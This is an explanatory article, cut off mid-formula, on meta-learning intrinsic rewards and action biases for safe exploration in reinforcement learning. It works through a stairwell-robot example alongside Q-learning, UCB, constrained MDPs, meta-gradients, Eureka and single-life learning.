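# Meta-learned intrinsic motivation for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and whether it can guide choices before actions are taken

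## What are intrinsic motivation, meta-learning and safe exploration?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. It cannot learn without trying actions, and some cause damage the first time they are tried. The aim of safe exploration is to keep that damage low while the agent gathers the experience it needs.

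One proposal copies evolution. Many young animals back away from a sheer drop without ever having fallen down one, because natural selection has made them wary. An engineer can try for the same effect by simulating many lifetimes and tuning, from one to the next, an internal signal that guides each new agent's exploration. This signal is a form of intrinsic motivation, and tuning it across lifetimes is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

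### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot is in a room with a charging dock and an open stairwell. Its state is the floor tile it stands on, and its actions are moves of one tile in four directions. After each move, it receives a new state and a reward: 10 for reaching the dock, −100 for falling down the stairs, and 0 for anything else. These rewards are extrinsic because they define the task and come from the environment. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

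A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

With γ = 0.9, a three-move route along the edge of the stairwell is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and a five-move route around the far wall is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.6. So a robot that never slips does better along the edge.

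To choose between moves the robot needs a value function, an estimate of the return that lies ahead. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table of these values and corrects one entry after every move:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here η is a learning rate and s′ is the new state. Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and η = 0.1. Until the robot falls, the entry for stepping off the edge is 0, like the entries around it. After one fall it is −10. The entry for stepping off from the next tile along is still 0, so the robot may have to fall again to correct it. This type of agent is called model-free because it acts on stored values and cannot predict where a move leads. A model-based agent predicts consequences with a model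 of the environment, and can foresee the fall if the model represents the stairs correctly.

### How agents usually explore

A robot that always took the move with the highest current estimate might find the long route first and never discover the short one. Designers therefore add exploration. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and the short route crosses two tiles where one of the four moves leads over the edge, random actions create a fall risk of 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5 per cent at each of those tiles, or about 5 per cent per trip. Over 100 trips, the chance of at least one fall exceeds 99 per cent. This risk remains even if the robot's table already has the correct value for the fall, because random actions are chosen without using the table. Epsilon-greedy also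 explores poorly. As Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the behaviour has no consistency over time, so the agent stays near where it began.

When actions are continuous, such as a wheel speed, designers usually add Gaussian noise instead. The policy proposes a speed μ(s), and the robot executes μ(s) + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero. Most draws are small, but a large one near the stairs has the same result as an unlucky random move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) starts from this inherent risk of noisy actions.

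The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, is less haphazard. Its natural setting is the bandit problem, which has a single state and several actions ("arms") with unknown average payouts. At step t the agent chooses

$$A_t=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q_t(a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}\,\right]$$

where N_t(a) counts how often it has tried arm a so far and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 2, at step 100, an arm with 4 tries gets a bonus of about 2.1 and an arm with 64 tries gets about 0.5. An untried arm has N = 0 and goes straight to the front of the queue. In a bandit where one arm is the stairwell, UCB guarantees a fall.

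That guarantee holds because the rule is optimistic, treating the unknown as promising until tried. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, objects that such optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, whereas a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. He studies an agent that can either abstain, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or commit, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. He proves that if every situation the agent meets is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out where committing would earn more than abstaining. Its average shortfall against the best policy then never shrinks to zero. The proof applies to his model of the problem, but the lesson carries over to the robot, which needs some knowledge from outside its own experience to be cautious before its first fall.

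### Rewards an agent generates for itself

Intrinsic rewards were first developed for a different problem, tasks in which extrinsic reward is rare. If the dock is forty moves away, a robot moving at random may never reach it and so never learn anything. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, normally after acting, and adds to the extrinsic reward. Aubret and colleagues write the usual combination as the weighted sum $r=\alpha r_{int}+\beta r_{ext}$.

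Two designs of intrinsic reward are common. Count-based novelty gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(s')}$ for arriving in state s′, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Prediction error gives a reward equal to the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, usually after a neural network has compressed both into a short list of features. A variant, random network distillation, does not predict the next state. ICLR Blogposts' *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms* gives its formula as $r_i=\lVert\hat f_t-f_t\rVert_2^2$, where f is the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network and f̂ is a second network's prediction of that output. The prediction is worst in unfamiliar states, so the reward is highest there.

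Hand-designed signals of this kind can reward the wrong behavior. An agent that earns reward for prediction error may stay in front of a source of random noise, since it will never learn to predict the next frame. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a similar problem with empowerment, a reward for having many controllable outcomes, where the agent can get stuck flipping a switch that has many settings. Rewarding novelty can also lead an agent into danger, because the foot of the stairs is as novel as any other unvisited place. If the designer forgot the −100 penalty for falling, a first fall would earn ten times as much reward as the hundredth visit to a safe tile. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared several such signals in grid worlds, some of which contained fatal dangers, and found that none was best in every world.

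In the broad sense, "intrinsic motivation" covers both intrinsic rewards and action biases, which change the probability of an action at the moment of choice. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for motivation that does not depend on past rewards and that acts before the choice. This timing has large consequences for safety. The second term of UCB fits the narrower definition, since it depends only on how often the agent has tried an action. Aubret and colleagues, following earlier work in developmental robotics, call a motivation intrinsic if it rests on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information means. By their definition, hunger is internal but not intrinsic, and a learned fear of stairwells is presumably not intrinsic either. The broad sense is the useful one for safety,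 where the content of the signal matters a great deal.

### Learning inside a lifetime and across lifetimes

Belikov observes that nature gives animals no reward function, so evolution must have produced their intrinsic preferences. Sandbrink and colleagues build the same division between evolution and lifetime learning into their agent. An inner loop learns within one lifetime, as an animal does. An outer loop plays the role of evolution, changing what each new inner loop starts with or what drives it.

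For the robot, the procedure might run as follows. The outer loop draws a simulated house from a task distribution, a set of houses with their probabilities. A robot with an empty value table learns in that house for 1,000 moves, under the influence of an intrinsic signal with adjustable parameters ψ. The outer loop records the extrinsic return over the whole lifetime, throws the value table away, and repeats this for a batch of houses. It then adjusts ψ in the direction that raises

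$$J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\psi}\left[G_{life}\right]$$

where M is the house and τ the robot's history in it. If ψ sets an intrinsic reward, researchers call the search for its best value the optimal reward problem. After enough houses, ψ may have come to penalise any approach to a dark gap in the floor. The robot in the real house starts with that ψ and, again, an empty table.

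The proposal moves the robot's harmful mistakes into simulation, where falling down the stairs many times uses only computing time. Its value depends on whether the simulated houses resemble the real one. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the outer loop would need very broad task distributions to produce forms of motivation that generalise.

### Safety while learning

To define success for the robot in the real house, we count a violation each time it enters a state or uses an action that the designer has marked as unsafe. Suppose two training methods each run the robot for 1,000 trips, and a person carries it back upstairs after every fall.

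| Trips | Falls, method A | Falls, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 40 | 2 |
| 101–300 | 20 | 2 |
| 301–1,000 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 11 |

Method A's finished policy is safer, with no falls, while Method B's has one per hundred trips. But B has only 11 falls during learning, compared with A's 60. Safe exploration usually means keeping violations low during learning, so B does better by that standard. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for measuring this, illustrates the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. At one fall per hundred trips, however, B's total would catch up with A's after another 4,900 trips. A good method needs to keep falls low both during learning and afterwards.

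The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to the reward a separate cost (say, 1 per violation) and a limit β:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\beta$$

J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost under the policy. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this constrained approach as the main formalism for safe exploration, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes it as prevalent. With a separate cost, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a fall should cancel out. If a fall is scored at −100, as above, and we ignore the discount on it, the robot gains by taking the edge route whenever its risk of falling there is below about 1.4 per cent. That threshold is a by-product of the numbers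 10, −100 and 0.9. With the constraint, the designer can set the tolerance directly, for example at β = 0.001.

A constraint on the finished policy does not ensure safety during training. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that the standard problem bounds J_c only for the last policy, while the training cost is proportional to the sum of J_c over every policy along the way. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring every intermediate policy to satisfy the constraints at every step into the indefinite future. Under that standard, a robot on a landing has already failed if it is rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake in time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar probabilistic guarantee that, under its assumptions, all policies executed in T iterations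 satisfy their constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, which is 99 per cent when T = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001.

### When nobody resets the robot

If no human can help the robot after a fall, it has to complete every trip without one. Even at method B's early rate of 2 per cent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 trips without falling. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, introduced the name single-life reinforcement learning for problems in which the agent has one long trial, with no resets and no human intervention. Their agent has data from a related environment and must complete a task once in a changed one, such as finding an object in a collapsed building. But they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so their setting has no equivalent of the stairwell. Sandbrink and colleagues kept the single trial but replaced the stored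 data with meta-learned motivation. They noted that exploring and avoiding excessive risk conflict much more when no reset is possible.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when some mistakes are permanent. If ε_t is the chance of an irreversible mistake at step t, the chance of surviving is the product of the terms (1 − ε_t), which shrinks to zero if the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. In one test, a simulated robot arm moved objects on a table, and they placed the goals progressively closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. When they added a shelf that caught the objects within the arm's reach, the share was zero, though objects left the table just as often. This is convincing evidence that the failures came from the mistake being permanent. Algorithms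 designed for safety also performed badly in the benchmark's navigation task. One model-based method learned a policy that avoided the trap entirely, but only after falling into it during exploration, much as method A does.

Under the product formula, survival stays likely if the risks from each trip add up to a small total. For example, a robot whose risk of falling starts at 2 per cent and halves with each trip has about a 96 per cent chance of never falling. Learning within its lifetime can reduce the risk, but the risk on the first trip depends on what the robot had before it started.

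It also matters whether exploration comes from the training procedure or from the policy. In epsilon-greedy, the training procedure determines when the agent makes a random move. But a policy can also learn to explore by itself. A robot trained in many different houses may learn to pause at a doorway and look for stairs, because looking increases its reward within the same episode. In the post *Exploring safe exploration*, Evan Hubinger calls the first kind across-episode exploration and the second within-episode exploration, and argues that safety research is mostly about making across-episode exploration less harmful. Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, replied that episode boundaries will probably become obsolete and the two kinds will merge. Hubinger largely agreed, but said we can still ask whether the outer optimiser rewards a given piece of exploration. For meta-learned motivation it does,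 because the outer loop scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes. The caution it produces can therefore only be as good as that score. If falls don't lower the simulated robots' score, the outer loop gives them no incentive to keep away from the stairs.

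## How can an outer loop learn a reward function?

Even if the simulated score counts falls, the outer loop must find an intrinsic reward that makes robots careful, and the best one may be quite different from the score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this search as the optimal reward problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and solved small cases by trying thousands of rewards one at a time. Later researchers have used gradients, ordinary reinforcement learning and, most recently, language models that write reward code.

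### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues separate two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The agent learns from a reward. The designer judges the agent by its fitness F(h), a score for the whole history h of its lifetime. Take a learning agent A, a set R of candidate reward functions and a distribution of environments E. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads to the highest expected fitness when A learns from it:

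$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big],\qquad h=\text{the history of } A \text{ learning from } r \text{ in } E$$

If fitness is the total extrinsic reward over a lifetime, this is the objective J(ψ) from the robot example, where ψ specifies the reward. The subscript A matters because a reward that suits one learning algorithm may not suit another.

An agent can achieve higher fitness by learning from a different reward than by learning from fitness itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the limits of real agents. An agent with little time to learn can do better with a reward that makes up for what it would fail to work out itself.

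In the first experiment of Singh and colleagues, the agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each they ran epsilon-greedy Q-learning in a sample of environments and averaged the fitness. This was the winner:

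| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The winning reward penalised a hungry agent by an extra 0.04 if it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best two-valued reward based on hunger alone included some penalty of this kind. When the penalty was larger, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

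This result is encouraging for safety because an outer loop that scored only meals still found a penalty for thirst. Thirst does no damage in itself but leads to trouble later, much as standing near the stairwell does. But each new agent began with values close to zero, so it had to become thirsty before it could learn to avoid thirst.

In one version of the second experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime, so the agent could not gain any fitness in the first half. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made opening boxes worthwhile during that time, and agents that learned from it were ready when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues remark that early events in a lifetime could also be negative and risk physical harm, but they did not test any such events.

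Exhaustive search works only when a reward has a few entries. A technical report by Barto (2010) describes a more scalable method, which calculates how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness, then adjusts the reward in the direction that increases fitness. Starting from a random reward, this method found good ones on the food-and-water task, the boxes task and a three-room grid.

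### A gradient through the agent's own learning

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) applied the gradient approach to neural networks. Zheng, Oh and Singh had already learned an intrinsic reward this way in 2018, but their method learned it for one task, within one lifetime, and maximised the return of a single episode. The 2020 method learns over many lifetimes and maximises the extrinsic return of each whole lifetime.

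At the start of a lifetime, the outer loop draws a task and gives the agent a new, random policy. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, receives the states, actions, extrinsic rewards and ends of episodes. Each time the agent reaches a state, the network outputs one number, the intrinsic reward. The policy learns only from this number, so the extrinsic reward can affect the policy only by changing the network's output.

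The policy's parameters θ change by policy gradient, a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it:

$$\theta_k=\theta_{k-1}+\eta\,G_\psi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_{k-1}}(a\mid s)$$

Here G_ψ is the discounted intrinsic reward from that action to the end of the episode, and ψ now stands for the reward network's parameters. The outer loop maximises the same J(ψ) as in the robot example, averaged over random starting policies θ₀ as well as tasks. Since the inner update is a differentiable formula, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

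$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{life}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\psi\theta_t\,\big]$$

The last factor in the product measures how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy by time t. The middle factor measures how that policy change would have altered the probability of the action the agent took. The first factor is the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime. If the return was bad, the outer loop changes the reward so that the action becomes less likely.

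### One update by hand

Suppose a robot stands at a fork, where left leads over the edge of a stairwell (reward −100) and right leads to its dock (reward 10). After each trip, a person puts it back at the fork. The robot goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the policy's only parameter. A new robot has θ = 0, so p = 0.5. Let ψ be the intrinsic reward for going left, and suppose ψ = 0.2 early in training. The inner learning rate η is 1.

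1. On its first trip the robot goes left, falls, and receives an intrinsic reward of 0.2. The derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.5, so θ becomes 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and p rises to 0.525.
2. The outer loop works out how much θ depended on ψ. The answer is η(1 − p) = 0.5.
3. On its second trip the robot goes left again and falls, for a return of −100. The derivative of log p is now 0.475, so the meta-gradient is −100 × 0.475 × 0.5 = −23.75.
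4. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, ψ drops from 0.2 to −0.0375.

In the first step, falling made the robot more likely to fall again because the policy learned only from the 0.2, not the −100. The outer loop corrected this for later robots. If the next one falls on its first trip, its p will drop slightly, to 0.495. A right turn on the second trip would also have lowered ψ, since the gradient would have been 10 × (−0.525) × 0.5 ≈ −2.6.

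The first trip adds nothing to the meta-gradient because the starting policy θ₀ does not depend on ψ. However long the outer loop trains, each new robot goes left on its first trip with probability one half. The second trip is not much safer. Zheng and colleagues pass the network's output through an arctangent, which keeps it above about −1.57. In this toy problem, a single fall with that maximum penalty would reduce p to 0.31, or only to 0.48 with the inner learning rate of 0.1 that they used on most tasks.

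### Shortening the calculation

A real lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, each depending on the ones before. Computing the exact gradient through all of them is infeasible, so Zheng and colleagues backpropagate through only N = 5 updates. This ignores any effect a reward has on the policy more than five updates later.

The extrinsic consequences of an action may also arrive much later. To include them, a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V_φ, learns to predict the return that remains in the lifetime. Its prediction replaces everything after the next n steps:

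$$G^{life}_t\approx r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\,V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

If falls usually ruin the rest of a simulated lifetime, V_φ will learn to predict a low return right after a fall, and the meta-gradient will include that drop in return. A hazard too rare to affect these predictions would have little influence on the meta-gradient.

The method needs a lot of simulation. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times. In their object tasks, each reward network update used five policy updates of four moves each, which comes to about 256 million moves across all lifetimes.

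### What the learned rewards encouraged

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on four grid-world tasks, training 30 new agents on each learned reward. In the first task, Empty Rooms, an invisible goal lay somewhere in four connected rooms. The goal stayed in place for each lifetime of 200 episodes, then moved for the next. The learned reward drew agents to unvisited squares until they found the goal, then stopped rewarding exploration. Agents learned faster from it than from the extrinsic reward or a count-based novelty bonus, which kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it.

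The second task, Random ABC, is more directly relevant to caution. A small room held three objects, and an episode ended when the agent touched one. The object values stayed fixed during each lifetime of 50 episodes. A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first episodes and then return to whichever was better. It penalized approaching B throughout the lifetime. The resulting returns were close to those of a hand-written strategy designed with the knowledge that B was always bad.

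So a learned reward can steer agents away from an object that is not worth visiting. But it also sent them to A, whose worst value is twice as bad as B's, because trying A raises the expected lifetime reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always picks C earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 on average over its lifetime, while one that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one earns about 19.3. B was a poor choice on average, so steering agents away from it does not show that the method avoids danger.

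Suppose the task were changed so that any negative value of A killed the agent. Half of all agents would die on their first visit to A, yet trying A first would still have the higher expected return, about 13.1 against 12.5. An outer loop that maximises this return would therefore favour a reward function that leads agents to try A first. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise death much more heavily or limit it with a separate constraint.

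The other two tasks tested longer chains of events. In Key-Box, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents with the learned reward did nearly as well as possible, while agents with only the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. In Non-stationary ABC, the values of A and C swapped between 1 and −1 every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative for the agent's favourite object a few episodes before the swap, so the agent was less committed to that object when it became harmful. This is some evidence that a learned reward can prepare an agent for a harmful change if the change happens on a regular schedule. However, it also made the policy more random just before each swap, when the other objects were still the bad ones.

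Zheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Performance dropped when the network received only the current step instead of the whole history. Replacing lifetime return with episode return lowered performance on all the tasks except Empty Rooms. If the outer loop scores each episode alone, an episode spent finding out that A is worth −0.8 counts only as a loss. Scoring the whole lifetime includes what the agent gained from that information, but also makes the outer loop more tolerant of bad episodes early in life.

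### Transfer to different agents

A reward for reaching certain states can still work if the agent's body or learning algorithm changes. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took the reward they had learned for Random ABC and gave it to agents with different controls. They swapped left with right and up with down for one group, and let another group also move diagonally. The reward still helped both groups learn. It also worked for Q-learning agents, though the outer loop had trained it only with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together.

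They compared this with two methods that carry a policy from task to task. MAML learns starting parameters that adapt quickly to a new task, and RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory. Both did poorly once the controls were swapped, because the behavior they had learned suited the old controls. Similarly, if someone wired the robot's wheels the wrong way round, a learned habit of steering left near the stairs would become dangerous, while a penalty for reaching the edge would still be correct.

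With the original controls, however, both policy methods did well from the first episodes, and RL² did better overall than the learned reward. Zheng and colleagues explain that knowledge stored in a reward is "slower to make an impact on behaviour" because it works only through learning, while knowledge stored in a policy takes effect at once. That delay may be acceptable in exchange for wider transfer if the agent only needs to finish a task eventually, but a penalty that first takes effect after a fall does not help a robot that cannot survive one.

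*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that the meta-gradient in the 2018 version works only if the inner agent learns by policy gradient. The paper derives an approximate update, based on a simplified model of the learner, that works with any reinforcement learning agent.

### Treating the agent's learning as a black box

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward network as a second agent whose action at each step is to choose a reward for the first. The second agent's objective is the extrinsic return that the first earns over its lifetime. The researchers train the second agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It learns by trial and error which rewards tend to lead to high lifetime returns, so the method doesn't require differentiating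 through the first agent's policy update or knowing the formula for that update.

This saves memory and computation, and it lets the inner agent use a more complex learning algorithm. The likely drawback is a noisier training signal, because the outer loop no longer tracks exactly how each reward changed the policy. Pappalardo and colleagues also note that a component trained this way could directly influence which actions the agent chooses, even where no gradient can pass through that choice. The same outer loop could therefore train a signal that guides the agent before it acts, like the action bias of Sandbrink and colleagues. Pappalardo and colleagues did not test this with their reward network.

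Their experiments used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each of three tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), they trained the reward network on 50 versions and tested it on 50 others. During training, the outer loop received a detailed extrinsic reward that measured partial progress. At test time, a new arm had 4,000 steps to learn, and the network received only a signal showing whether the arm had succeeded. Arms that learned from the network succeeded more often than arms that learned from the detailed reward. Arms given only the success signal made little or no progress.

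These results are better than one might expect from 4,000 steps, although they rest on three training runs of each learned reward. They would probably have looked worse on a measure of safety. Each episode lasted 500 steps and the policy was updated after every four episodes, so each arm made its first 2,000 moves, half the total, with a random policy. The learned reward could not influence any of those moves.

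In a harder test, Pappalardo and colleagues trained the network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others. The learned reward still improved new policies on the unfamiliar tasks, but success rates were much lower. A reward can also fail on a familiar task if a new version offers a shortcut that was absent in training. The researchers then tried learning an advantage function instead of a reward. An advantage function estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average. It did slightly better in some cases but had the same weakness on new kinds of task.

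A black-box search can be much simpler. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) divided the screen of the video game Pong into three regions and gave each a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received when the ball was there. They trained an agent on each of the eight combinations and gradually eliminated the worst. When the goal was to lose, the surviving reward was zero everywhere, since an agent that learns nothing loses anyway. This kind of search picks whichever reward best achieves the goal, even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

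### Learning only the weight on curiosity

Some recent methods keep a hand-designed bonus and learn only its weight, λ. Researchers usually set this weight by trial and error. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), for example, chose 0.03 after testing several values and used it in every environment. Its results show why some bonus may be necessary. In runs with a penalty and no bonus, no agent reached the goal in 20 million steps. With a bonus, agents first reached it within a few thousand steps, even when the bonus was only about a third the size of the penalty.

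In *Meta-learning adaptive intrinsic reward weighting for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Ziki (2026) trained a small recurrent network to adjust λ as the agent learns. The outer loop was an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network and moves towards those that lead an agent to collect more extrinsic reward over its whole training. After the network was trained on two grid-world tasks, agents using it earned higher final returns than agents using fixed curiosity methods on every test task, including one with a new objective. *SuS* (2026) also learns the weights on two bonuses, one for keeping to a coherent strategy and one for reaching strategically new situations.

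This is a weak tool for safety because turning λ down makes the agent less curious about safe and dangerous places alike. Ziki's network receives the rewards and the agent's actions as input but not the state, so it could not detect a stairwell that the robot was approaching.

### Language models that write the reward

In another current approach, a language model writes the reward function as a short program. Eureka, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, is the best-known example. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the approach back to Singh and colleagues and describes one round of Eureka on the Meta-World button task. The language model read a description of the task and wrote eight reward programs. Eureka trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. The language model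 then revised the best program for the next round, using data on how each part of the reward had changed during training.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems on 21 simulated robotics tasks and found that most performed about equally well. It also tested 30 proposed improvements separately, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of each policy that had the highest value of its own reward during training.

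For safe exploration, the main difference from the earlier work is that Eureka's outer loop scores the trained policy, while Singh and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues score a whole lifetime, including early mistakes. If one reward program causes a thousand simulated falls and then produces a perfect policy, and another causes ten falls and produces a slightly worse one, Eureka will score the first higher. That is reasonable if all training takes place in simulation and the finished policy never learns again. But a high score is no reason to expect that a new robot learning from the same reward in a real house would be careful.

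Singh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Pappalardo and colleagues measured fitness, return or task success, but none counted violations during learning. The closest thing to a safety measurement comes from the language-model work, and it covers finished policies. Two researchers watched recordings of trained robots to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that scored well on the benchmark's own reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

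## Does it matter whether the signal comes before or after the action?

With a learned reward, the robot at the fork still had an even chance of falling on its first trip, however long the outer loop trained. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that a model-free agent cannot foresee a reward that arrives after it acts, so the reward cannot stop it from taking a dangerous action for the first time. They argue that an action bias can prevent that first mistake because it changes the action probabilities at the moment of choice. They add that this is particularly relevant in single-life learning.

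The argument holds for the intended agent, which is model-free and starts each life with no learned values. It is weaker for other agents, and even a signal that comes before the action may offer little protection.

### The narrow definition of intrinsic motivation

Under Sandbrink and colleagues' narrow definition, intrinsic motivation can depend on past actions but not on past rewards. They conclude that it must come from adaptation across generations, because nothing else could make it sensitive to which behaviour leads to reward. A shorter version of the work, *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues), emphasises timing and defines intrinsic motivation as "bonuses to actions before action selection".

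A signal can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. The UCB bonus meets both. A count-based novelty reward also ignores past extrinsic rewards, but it arrives after the choice. A bias network that takes the agent's rewards as input acts before the choice but depends on past rewards. Sandbrink and colleagues use such a network in one task, where payouts change partway through the agent's lifetime, though they say a signal announcing the change could replace the rewards. For preventing accidents, timing is the part of the definition that matters.

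They also separate the bias from the reward for a reason unrelated to accidents. An agent that learns from both intrinsic and extrinsic reward ends up with one value function for the mixture. If the bias stays outside the value function, the learned values describe extrinsic reward alone, which makes them easier to interpret and to revise when the environment changes.

### Ten actions, one of them lethal

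Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, one of which kills it. The other nine give no reward at first, so all its learned values stay at zero and it picks at random. If the only protection is a penalty that follows the lethal action, the risk of death on the first choice is 10 per cent, however large the penalty. Over ten choices the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Now give the agent a bias. Sandbrink and colleagues' agent has an extrinsic policy, which comes from its learned values, and an intrinsic policy, which comes from a network trained across lifetimes. It chooses from a weighted average of the two:

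$$\pi_{agent}(a)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{ext}(a)+\alpha\,\pi_{int}(a)$$

They set α to 0.5. Even if the outer loop works perfectly and the intrinsic policy gives the lethal action zero probability, the risk on the first choice is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 per cent, and over ten choices it is about 40 per cent. That is an improvement, but still a high risk for an agent with one life. However, they chose 0.5 to make the influence of the bias easy to study, and their bandit tasks, covered in the next section, contained no lethal action.

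A signal that comes before the action helps only if it favours the right actions, and it can otherwise make things worse. With the UCB bonus, which puts untried actions first, this agent would be certain to die within ten choices, compared with a 65 per cent chance if it chose at random.

### How a later reward can guide an earlier choice

Sandbrink and colleagues grant that the distinction "partially collapses" for an agent that plans. Suppose the robot at the fork has a model of the house. It simulates going left, the model predicts that it will end up at the bottom of the stairs, and the robot applies its learned reward function to that predicted state. The reward is negative, so the robot goes right. The outer loop trained the function to score moves after they happened, but here the robot uses it to choose a move before making it.

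This works only if the model already predicts the fall. A robot that learns its model from scratch in each lifetime may have to fall first, as the model-based agent in Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark did. The robot must also be able to compute the reward for states it has only imagined. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the reward network takes the whole lifetime history as input, including extrinsic rewards, so the robot would have to predict those too.

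A model-free agent can benefit from a later reward by generalising. In a value table, one fall corrects one entry. In a neural network, different states share parameters, so a penalty in one state can make the same action less likely in others. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, calculated how far this effect can go. They considered a policy that scores each action by a weighted sum of the state's features and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Suppose an action has been a bad choice in every state visited so far. Under their assumptions, its probability in a new state s* after T updates satisfies

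$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

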